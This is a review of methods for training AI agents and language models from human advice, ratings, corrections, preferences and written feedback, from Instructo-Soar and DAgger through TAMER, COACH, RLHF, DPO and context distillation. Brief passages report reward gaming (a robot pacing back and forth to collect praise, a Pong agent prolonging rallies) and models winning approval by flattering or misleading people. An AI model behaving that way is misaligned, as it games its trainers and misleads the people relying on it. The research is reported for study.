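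Replaying the whole "pick up" sequence at once kept the robot still for about 11 seconds. When the agent replayed one instruction at a time, the longest pause fell to about 2 seconds, but it then generalised only one step per repetition of the task, starting with the last step. A nine-step procedure for putting one block to the left of another took nine repetitions to generalise. When the instructor divided the procedure into subtasks, it took six repetitions, but the number of instructions rose from nine to 13.

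Huffman and Laird point out that an agent that asks only at impasses won't ask when its method works but is inefficient. It also wouldn't have asked in the case of the duplicate institutions, because no impasse arose. Instructo-Soar also couldn't handle incorrect knowledge, which presumably includes wrong statements from its instructor.

*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) describes a neural network that takes advice and can correct it through later experience. The network estimates the utility of each action, which is the future reward expected from it. An observer can give it advice at any time in a simple programming language. Nandivada's (2000) course slides on an earlier version of the work, *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, give an example: if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, move east and then north.

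The system inserts such a rule by adding hidden units to the network. In an invented example, a new unit gives a weight of 4 each to "enemy near to the west" and "obstacle near to the north", and has a threshold of 6. It switches on only when both are true, and its output then raises the utility of moving east. For the second move, the network also receives its previous action as an input, so that it goes north only after going east. Further training adjusts these weights like any others in the network. If moving east in that situation keeps leading to low reward, the advice gradually loses its effect.

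*Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1994) tested that earlier version in a game. Without advice, agents earned an average total reward of 1.32 after 3,000 episodes. Agents that received one of four pieces of advice after 1,000 episodes, and then trained for 2,000 more, averaged between 1.72 and 2.01. Giving the advice at the start or after 2,000 episodes led to about the same final reward. Instructions for eliminating enemies raised the average number captured from 0.15 to 0.44, and instructions for escaping when surrounded raised survival from 32.7 actions to 46.2. All four pieces of advice were good, so these gains don't show how quickly the network would recover from bad advice. The observer also had to write a small program, which rules out most people.

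### Advice as the right action

An adviser who can't state a rule may still be able to show what they would do. Najar and Chetouani don't count demonstrations as advice, but an expert who shows what to do in a situation the learner reached through its own actions is correcting it.

The simplest way to use an expert's actions is to record the expert doing the task and train a policy to copy them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) explains why this can go badly. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert met, and the task takes T steps. When the policy acts alone, a mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to copy and so makes more mistakes. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the policy's expected total loss can exceed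 the expert's by as much as T²ε, compared with at most Tε if mistakes didn't lead to unfamiliar situations. Roughly, the policy makes its first mistake with a probability of up to Tε, and that mistake can add to the loss on up to T steps.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. This guarantees nothing, because 100 steps can't cost more than 100 anyway. A case that Ross and colleagues cite is less extreme. A program predicts a sequence one item at a time, and each prediction depends on the one before. In training it always saw the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own output, so an error carries over to later items until another error happens to cancel it. The expected number of mistakes is

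T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2,

which is about 29 for these values. So a program that is wrong 1% of the time in training is wrong 29% of the time in use.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, addresses this by collecting the expert's answers in the situations that the learner actually reaches:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy to copy the expert's actions.
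2. Run the policy, and have the expert say what they would have done in each situation it reaches.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The expert can also control some of the steps in early rounds, because a poor policy would otherwise spend much of its time in situations that a better policy would never reach.

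Ross and colleagues prove that at least one of the resulting policies has an expected total cost of at most

the expert's cost + u · T · ε_N + a constant.

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. ε_N is the average error of the best single policy on the situations from all N rounds. For a task of 100 steps with u = 1 and ε_N = 0.01, u · T · ε_N is 1, compared with 100 under the earlier bound.

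The improvement depends on u being small, which it is when an expert can recover from a slip within a few steps. If one slip ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 100. ε_N may also be higher than 0.01. The first ε measured errors only on the expert's runs, while ε_N also covers situations that the learner's mistakes led to, and a single policy may be unable to handle them all well. The proof also assumes unlimited attempts in each round, a strongly convex loss function that is never smaller than the rate of disagreement with the expert, and a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT.

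DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where the expert was a person, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. On-policy distillation of hints is closely related, but it replaces the expert with a teacher that sees the hint.

### Taking over from a robot

DAgger is hard for a human expert to use because they have to say how they would steer while the learner is steering, and so can't feel how the car responds to them. In HG-DAgger (2019), the person instead watches the learner drive, takes control when it is heading for trouble, brings it back to safety and hands control back. The system adds only the person's actions during these takeovers to its training data. It also records how uncertain the learner was when the person stepped in, and uses this to set a level of uncertainty above which the learner is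 likely to be unsafe and need help.

A robot that only copies a person's corrections won't get much better than that person, so HIL-SERL (2024) combines corrections with reinforcement learning. The robot practises on its own, a classifier detects whether it has succeeded, and a person steps in with a remote control when the robot gets stuck. The corrections go into the training data, but the robot can depart from them if it finds something that works better. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, it achieved near-perfect success on precise tasks such as fitting a memory module into a circuit board.

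In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to a large model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. Its method, called Recap, trains a second network to predict how close the robot is to finishing a task. Recap labels an action "good" if it has a positive advantage, meaning that it brings the robot closer to finishing than expected, and "bad" otherwise. It always labels a human's actions "good" when the human takes over. The main model trains on both kinds of action with their labels, and in use it is given the "good" label so that it produces good actions. On the hardest tasks, which included making espresso, Recap more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

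Labelling every human action as good is convenient, but it assumes that the operator is competent. A takeover also implies that something was going wrong just before it, and methods that copy only the person's actions ignore this. In Recap, the second network can use the outcomes of the attempts to learn that something was going wrong.

### Advice as a rating

Some people can't do a task, or can't explain what went wrong, but can still tell whether it is going well. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a simulated helicopter, where someone without the expertise to demonstrate the flying could still judge the result. A rating requires less of the adviser than a rule or a correction, but it also contains less information, so what the designers assume it means matters more.

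Researchers first used such ratings as rewards and later found it more efficient to treat them as information about the policy, according to *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018). One problem with using them as rewards is that an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. If a trainer presses "good" whenever a robot steps towards a door, the robot may collect more reward by stepping back and forth than by going through the door.

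TAMER, the method that Knox and Stone introduced, avoids this by looking only one step ahead. It learns to predict the trainer's rating for each action in each situation, and picks the action with the highest prediction. There is no need to add up future ratings, because a trainer who presses "good" has presumably already thought about where the action leads. If the agent predicts a rating Ĥ and the trainer gives h, the update is, in its simplest form,

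new Ĥ = old Ĥ + step size × (h − old Ĥ).

The agent doesn't update its predictions when the trainer gives no rating, since the trainer may have looked away or left. It also doesn't need to try random actions. If the trainer keeps rating an action badly, the rating the agent predicts for it falls below that of another action, and the agent tries that one. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later version, VI-TAMER, that does add up future ratings. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes another extension, in which the final policy is a weighted average of one learned from a person and one learned from the environment's rewards.

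In policy shaping, a rating is evidence about whether the action was right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), assume that each label is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is right is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 0.80, two give 0.94, and one "right" plus one "wrong" give 0.50. If C is 0.5, the labels have no effect. The agent multiplies this evidence by what it has learned from its own rewards. Suppose its own experience gives the first of two actions a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.7. One "right" for the first action changes the odds to 0.3 × 0.8 against 0.7 × 0.2, so its probability rises to 0.63.

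Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program standing in for the teacher. Scores are the gain in total reward over learning without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward. With perfect feedback after every action, policy shaping scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, while the best of three rival methods scored 0.58 and 0.16. When feedback came half the time and was 80% accurate, policy shaping scored higher than the best rival on Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but lower on Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25). The formula treats each label as a separate piece of evidence. This assumption suits the simulated teacher, which is given the right action and makes errors at random. A person with a mistaken belief would give the same wrong label every time, and after ten such labels the agent would be almost certain that the label was right.

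Both methods also assume that an action deserves the same rating regardless of how the learner usually behaves. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by having people train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants first learned which kind of dog they had, then watched it behave that way twice. On the third run, every dog took the roundabout route. Participants rated each step from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (high praise).

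| How the dog had behaved before | Average rating of the first step on the third run |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised a step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished the same step otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that a rating resembles an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. Suppose the bad dog usually walks through green, worth 0, the alright dog takes the detour, worth 5, and the good dog takes the best route, worth 10. The detour's advantage is then +5 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −5 for the good dog.

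The ratings don't match this pattern very well. The alright dog's behaviour didn't change, so its rating should have been near zero, but it was the lowest of the three, though not significantly lower than the good dog's. People may have been impatient with a dog that wasn't improving. The experiment gives good evidence that ratings depend on the learner's behaviour, but weaker evidence that they measure advantage.

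The resulting algorithm, COACH, uses each rating directly as the advantage. It changes the policy's parameters by

learning rate × rating × gradient of ln π(a | s),

so a positive rating always makes the action more likely. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that this converges to a local optimum if the ratings really are advantages. To give exact advantages, a trainer would have to know the learner's policy, and in practice people can only estimate it from what the learner does.

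The three methods respond differently to a single press of "good". MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, with many quick presses that added up to a high rating. They then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer pressed "good" once. The table adds invented numbers to this situation and simplifies the robot to two actions. The press counts as 1, the TAMER step size and the COACH learning rate are both 0.5, and C is 0.8.

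| Method | Before the press | After the press |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | predicts a rating of 4 for staying and 3 for moving | predicts 2.5 for staying and 3 for moving |
| Policy shaping | staying is right with probability 0.50 | staying is right with probability 0.80 |
| COACH | stays with probability 0.60 | stays with probability 0.69 |

With TAMER, the praise for staying still makes the robot move. The robot had predicted a rating of 4 and received 1, so it lowered its prediction for staying to below its prediction for moving. The real robot also drove forward after a single reward for staying still. With policy shaping or COACH, the praise makes staying more likely. COACH's effect shrinks as the behaviour becomes established. If the robot already stays with probability 0.95, the same praise raises this only to about 0.952.

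In a larger test, MacGlashan and colleagues taught a wheeled TurtleBot five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, much faster than a person can react, so COACH applied each rating to the action from about 0.2 seconds earlier and, to a lesser extent, to those before it. COACH learned each behaviour in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. In the back-and-forth task, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. In the other task, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole approach, but TAMER can't apply a reward to a long series of past actions. The trainer was a co-author of the paper and deliberately used strategies that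 suit COACH, such as giving less praise as the robot improved. A trainer who didn't reduce the praise might see a smaller difference.

If people's standards change in this way, their old ratings become unreliable. Praise that a bad dog earned for its detour would mislead a good dog that learned from the same records. Developers who store ratings to train later models therefore need to know how the learner was behaving when people rated it. Asking people to compare two outputs avoids part of this problem, because they judge both by the same standard.

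## Learning from preferences between answers

A preference is a judgement that one attempt is better than another, so designers don't have to invent numeric rewards. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) note that numeric rewards typically need a lot of expert hand-tuning, while comparisons are often more intuitive. In one simulated medical treatment, for example, researchers had to choose a reward for the patient's death and settled on −60. A doctor might not know whether −60 is right but still know which of two treatments went better.

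Some of the early work was motivated by swarm robotics, where the goal is for the swarm as a whole. An expert therefore cannot write a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do, but can recognise a good result. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the agent shows the expert one behaviour at a time. The expert says whether it is better than the best one so far, and the agent updates its estimate of what the expert values and picks the next behaviour. On two standard test problems, one of them a simulation of cancer treatment, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy.

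The agent keeps the number of rankings low by carefully choosing which behaviours to show the expert. Suppose the best behaviour so far is worth 5. One candidate is certainly worth 5.5, and another is equally likely to be worth 8 or 1. The second is worth only 4.5 on average, but if it turns out to be worth 1, the expert keeps the current best. Showing it therefore leaves the agent with a behaviour worth 6.5 on average (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5), against 5.5 for the safe candidate. APRIL approximates this calculation.

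### Turning comparisons into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each attempt, and the usual way to get one from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, often written σ(r_A − r_B). If the rewards are equal, the chance that A is preferred is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

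To train a reward model, developers start with a neural network that outputs one number per answer, and adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison they minimise

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

Suppose the network currently gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. If the person prefers A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the person prefers B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap nearly three times as strongly. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A, these effects cancel out when the gap is about 1.

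In practice, few pairs of answers come up more than once. The network learns from many different pairs which features of an answer people like, so it can score answers that nobody has compared. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. It can't fit the preferences of people who usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

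### Backflips and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this work for much harder tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then watched pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. For each pair, they chose the better clip, called the pair a tie, or said they couldn't compare the two. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. Meanwhile, the agent kept practising with the reward model's predictions as its reward, and the reward model kept training on the new comparisons.

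People make slips even when the answer is obvious, so the team assumed that 10% of choices were random. For a pair whose rewards differ by 5, this assumption lowers the loss for a slip from 5.0 to 2.9, so the slip distorts the reward model less.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks without seeing the true reward. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, in under an hour. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained with the standard algorithm on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game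 are confusing.

To choose which clips to show, the system trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept the ones the models disagreed on most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation and would prefer to pick the questions whose answers would help most. Disagreement shows that the system is uncertain about a pair, but the uncertainty may be about something that doesn't affect the task.

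The timing of the comparisons also matters. In one test, the team collected all of them at the start of training. An agent playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model was trained only on comparisons of early play, so its predictions were poor for the kind of play the agent developed later.

In a controlled test, the team also had a program give either the true total reward of each clip or only which of two clips was better. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, but neither method was consistently better on Atari. Comparing takes effort, though, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. A person has to watch two attempts to give one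 judgement, whereas with TAMER or COACH they watch one.

### InstructGPT

Using a reward model trained on human judgements in this way became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, with the help of about 40 contractors. The resulting model, InstructGPT, went through three stages:

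1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 other prompts, the model produced several answers and contractors ranked them. The team trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. The model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning raised the scores. A KL penalty kept the model close to the one from the first stage.

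Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so one ranking produces many comparisons. But each answer appears in several pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as independent examples, the reward model trained on each answer many times and overfitted after one pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step solved this.

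People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should only use information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

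The people who judged these answers came from the same small group whose preferences had trained the model. Contractors who had provided no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not simply learned that group's quirks. But the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices with 72% accuracy. Training therefore pushes the model towards a typical contractor's taste, which may differ from what the user who wrote the prompt wanted.

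### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF is complicated to run. During the last stage, developers need the model being trained, a frozen copy of it for the KL penalty, the reward model and often another network to estimate average rewards. The model being trained must also keep generating new answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that much of this is unnecessary.

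Their method, DPO, starts from the goal of that last stage, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the frozen reference model. The best possible policy for this goal has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The best policy then gives the first answer a probability of 0.73. If β is 0.5, which allows more drift from the reference model, this rises to 0.88.

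Z(x) is too expensive to compute for real answers, because it sums over every possible text. But the formula can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model. With y_w as the preferred answer and y_l as the rejected one, it is

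loss = −ln σ( β · ln( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · ln( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ).

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The difference is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of only 53%. To reach 73%, training must raise the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by a factor of about 22,000. If each answer has 100 tokens, each token's probability need only rise by about 5% in the preferred answer and fall by about as much in the other.

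DPO thus removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning and the need to generate answers during training, but it still needs the comparisons and the reference model. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard RLHF. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The largest models in these experiments had 6 billion parameters. DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, as the Pong agent did in the test that went wrong. Rafailov and colleagues leave open how far DPO can over-optimise.

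In 2026, developers mostly use preference training for qualities that verifiers can't check, such as tone, clarity and general helpfulness. Where a verifier exists, they have good reason to use it for the reward, partly because people sometimes approve of answers that flatter or mislead them. DeepSeek-R1's training also followed this division.

### When every answer is wrong

Preferences are less useful when a system is stuck. Suppose the agent that listed an institution twice makes four attempts. All four contain the duplicate, and one also leaves out an institution. A person will rank that one last, and training will make such omissions rarer. But the ranking doesn't show that the other three attempts are also wrong.

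Comparisons between answers to one problem can't show that all of them failed, because only the difference between their rewards counts. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit a comparison exactly as well as rewards of −9 and −10. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the rewards changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. If all the answers were wrong, DPO would only make one wrong answer more likely relative to another.

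Ranking failed attempts can still help a model learn. If all four attempts fail, a verifier would give each a reward of 0, and GRPO would learn nothing from them. In Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, and people helped by favouring the clips in which it came closer to doing so. This works when some failures are closer to success than others and the adviser can see which, but not when every attempt lacks the same step.

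A comparison also carries very little information. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) describes it as one bit per pair, but that is the maximum. If the reward model already predicts the choice with 73% confidence, the answer adds about 0.84 bits on average. A person can name one fault among 1,000 equally likely ones in a single sentence, while identifying it through yes-or-no answers takes at least ten, even if each answer halves the number of possibilities.

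### Training on written feedback

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) used written feedback to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. A model summarised 100 posts, and the researchers wrote down what was wrong with each summary. The model then wrote 20 revisions of each summary with the feedback in its prompt. A program picked the revision whose meaning was closest to the feedback, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce that revision from the post alone.

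Judges preferred the trained model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. With only 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of 5 points. The method also needed a large model. In a separate test of removing particular offensive words from a sentence as instructed, the largest version of GPT-3 was exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.7%.

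The follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), used up to 5,000 pieces of feedback from paid annotators. It also set a harder standard, because the annotators wrote new reference summaries that judges preferred to those written by Reddit users 72% of the time.

| Method, with 5,000 training examples where it uses any | Preferred to the human summary |
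|---|---|
| Model that wrote the first drafts, without further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on those first drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions made with feedback | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model picking the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

Fine-tuning on written feedback worked better than the other kinds of fine-tuning, but not as well as using a reward model trained on comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries from the model without fine-tuning. That method has to generate 64 summaries for each one it delivers, which gives it a slightly unfair advantage. Combining the two methods worked best, which suggests that written feedback and comparisons provide different information.

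The second study did not reproduce the impressive result from 100 examples. With that many, the new model did worse than the one that wrote the first drafts. Scheurer and colleagues think the feedback may explain much of the difference. In the first study, they wrote it themselves and often said what the summary should contain, so revisions that resembled it were usually good. The annotators' comments in the second study were more varied, and choosing revisions by resemblance was no better than choosing at random. The team instead used a language model to judge which revision best followed the feedback.

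Some of the improvement in the revisions also came just from trying again. Judges preferred the revision to the first draft 59% of the time when the model had no feedback, and 64% when it did. Selecting the best of five raised this to 69%. Even then, only 57% of revisions fixed the most important problem the annotator had named.

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, came closest to testing the method on problems where a model was actually stuck. They gave a model with 6.1 billion parameters a set of basic Python problems and collected feedback only on those it failed in every attempt. One problem asked for the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorted the list and added the first three numbers, and the annotator pointed out that it should ignore zero and negative numbers. This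 takes one extra line of code, but ranking programs that all made the same mistake would not have shown the model what to add.

The model could make some use of such comments even before training. With the right feedback in its prompt, it repaired 13.8% of these programs within ten attempts, compared with 4.0% when the feedback was about something else. The team trained one copy of the model on repairs that annotators had written. They kept only its repairs that passed the unit tests, then fine-tuned a second copy to write those programs without seeing the feedback. On new problems, the second copy's success rate on the first attempt rose by 10 percentage points, a relative gain of 38%. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own solutions gave a result 14 points lower. Feedback written by a language model worked far less well than feedback from people, though language models have improved greatly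 since.

Annotators earned $23 for each example of this feedback, which took them an average of 27 minutes, including the time to repair the program themselves. The contractors who compared video clips could have made about 400 judgements in that time. When the task is to choose between answers that already work, those 400 judgements may well be better value.

The unit tests also helped by filtering out repairs based on misunderstood feedback. The summarising experiments had no such filter. In all three studies, the model trained on the finished revision and never on the comment itself. In the Python example, it would have imitated the lines that were already correct along with the one that was fixed. Self-distillation avoids this by keeping the comment in the teacher's prompt during training.

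## Training advice into a model's weights

Keeping the adviser's comment in the teacher's prompt is the basis of context distillation, which trains a model to respond without a piece of text as it would respond with it. For a question x and advice c, training reduces

D( π_teacher(y | x, c) ‖ π_student(y | x) ),

the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the possible answers y.

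Training on a single question isn't enough, because the student may memorise the answer. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines internalising a text as matching the teacher on many different questions. For the hint about duplicate institutions, these might include questions about cities or co-authors. A language model can generate the questions and the teacher supplies the answers, so nobody has to write answers by hand.

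### The teacher's attempts or the student's

In the older form of context distillation, the teacher sees the advice and writes the answers, and the student learns to give those answers a high probability. The student therefore gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, a problem that DAgger solves for imitation learning. On-policy distillation solves it by having the student write the answers. The teacher, which still sees the advice, then scores them.

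The direction of the KL divergence matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. In an invented example, a teacher with a hint writes each of two correct programs with probability 0.49 and a wrong one with probability 0.02. The table compares a student that gives all three programs equal probability with one that gives the first correct program 0.96 and the others 0.02 each.

| | Spread-out student | Committed student |
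|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (teacher first) | 0.32 | 1.24 |
| Reverse KL (student first) | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Chance of writing the wrong program | 33% | 2% |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out student, because the committed student hardly ever writes a program that the teacher writes half the time. Reverse KL is lower for the committed student, because the spread-out student often writes a program that the teacher rarely writes. When any correct answer will do, the committed student is better, although it has nearly lost one of two good methods.

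Designers can compute either divergence on either model's text, but they usually pair forward KL with the teacher's attempts and reverse KL with the student's. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared these two combinations in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*. The figures are percentages of test tasks solved.

| Task and model | No advice | Advice in the prompt | Trained on teacher's attempts, forward KL | Trained on student's attempts, reverse KL |
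|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Frozen Lake (a grid game), Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| Medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Safety classification, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

Training on the student's own attempts did better in most of these tests, though the margin on Frozen Lake is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The two methods differ in both which attempts they use and the direction of the divergence, so we can't tell from this comparison which matters more. Both kinds of training also beat leaving the advice in the prompt. For mathematics and the game, the advice consisted of lessons a model wrote down from its own attempts. For the other tasks, Ye and colleagues used prompts that an earlier project had optimised, so none of the advice came directly from an adviser.

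### Coaching an agent in rounds

Alakuijala and colleagues used human advice throughout. Their agent, based on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, worked on two benchmarks. ToolQA consists of questions about databases on subjects such as flights, businesses and academic papers. OfficeBench contains office tasks, such as turning a calendar into a spreadsheet and emailing it to a manager.

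Before the first round of training, the team watched the agent work and wrote guidance for each kind of task, including tool descriptions, usage examples and a recommended order of steps. The agent solved 66.1% of ToolQA's test tasks when its prompt contained only the descriptions of the relevant tools, and 96.9% with the full guidance. The agent then solved every training task several times with the guidance, and the student learned to match the agent's probabilities at each step.

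The student still saw a little of the guidance. Each time it built the student's prompt, the training program removed each section of the guidance with probability 0.9, a technique called hint dropout. Alakuijala and colleagues wanted the student to keep paying attention to its prompt and to learn different parts of the guidance at different times. With dropout, the agent solved 91.8% of ToolQA tasks and 82.8% of OfficeBench tasks, compared with 91.3% and 79.4% when the student saw no guidance. Both differences are within about one standard error, so the benefit is uncertain. Removing only half of the sections was clearly worse on ToolQA (86.4%).

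The second and third rounds dealt with the mistakes that remained:

1. The agent attempts the training tasks without hints, and a program compares its results with the known answers.
2. A person reads some of the failed attempts, describes each kind of mistake and writes a hint for it.
3. A reviewer looks for every step at which that mistake occurs. The reviewer is the same language model as the agent, with the description of the mistake in its prompt.
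4. At those steps only, a program adds the hint to the end of the agent's prompt, and the agent writes several new versions of its next action.
5. The student learns to produce these actions without the hint.

This method takes the situations from the student's attempts and the next action from the teacher, so it falls between the two kinds of training that Ye and colleagues compared. It also saves human effort, because a person describes a mistake once and the reviewer finds the other cases of it. Over both rounds, the team wrote 36 corrective hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench. In the second round, the reviewer matched the ToolQA hints to 99 separate steps.

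To avoid catastrophic forgetting, the team mixed in complete attempts at tasks that the corrections covered poorly, which raised the final success rates by about 1.5 points.

The table shows the percentage of test tasks each model solved. The untrained models' prompts had guidance for every kind of task, and the team had adjusted that guidance separately for each model. The trained agent's prompt had no guidance.

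| | ToolQA | ToolQA, unseen question types | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 88.4 | 74.7 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.5 | 74.6 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o | 92.8 | 87.1 | 89.9 |
| Trained agent, round 1 | 91.8 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Trained agent, round 2 | 95.7 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| Trained agent, round 3 | 97.9 | 86.4 | 90.3 |

The trained agent was also cheaper to run. It read about 5,600 tokens per ToolQA task, while the untrained Llama read about 75,000.

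The 97.9% comes from a fairly easy test. ToolQA's questions follow 100 templates, such as how many extra minutes a given flight took, and every template appeared in both the training and the test tasks. When the team kept some templates out of training, the final agent solved 86.4% of the questions based on them, slightly fewer than GPT-4o did. The third round added 2.2 points on familiar templates but only 0.6 on new ones.

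The content of the hints may explain this. Some are general, such as a reminder to print a value before using it. Many others are nearly complete solutions for one type of question, with the exact columns to select and the code to run. Even expert coaches make mistakes, since the instruction in one of these solutions is to count ratings above 4.5, but its code counts ratings of 4 and above.

OfficeBench is a better test of new problems because its tasks don't share templates. The agent scored 9 points higher than the untrained Llama there, which is a substantial improvement. It beat GPT-4o by only 0.4 points, a difference of less than one task out of about 86.

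The authors did the coaching themselves. They think typical machine-learning engineers could do it too, which is plausible, but they didn't test this. The experiment provides even less evidence about advice from an accountant or a nurse, who would know more about the task but less about the model.

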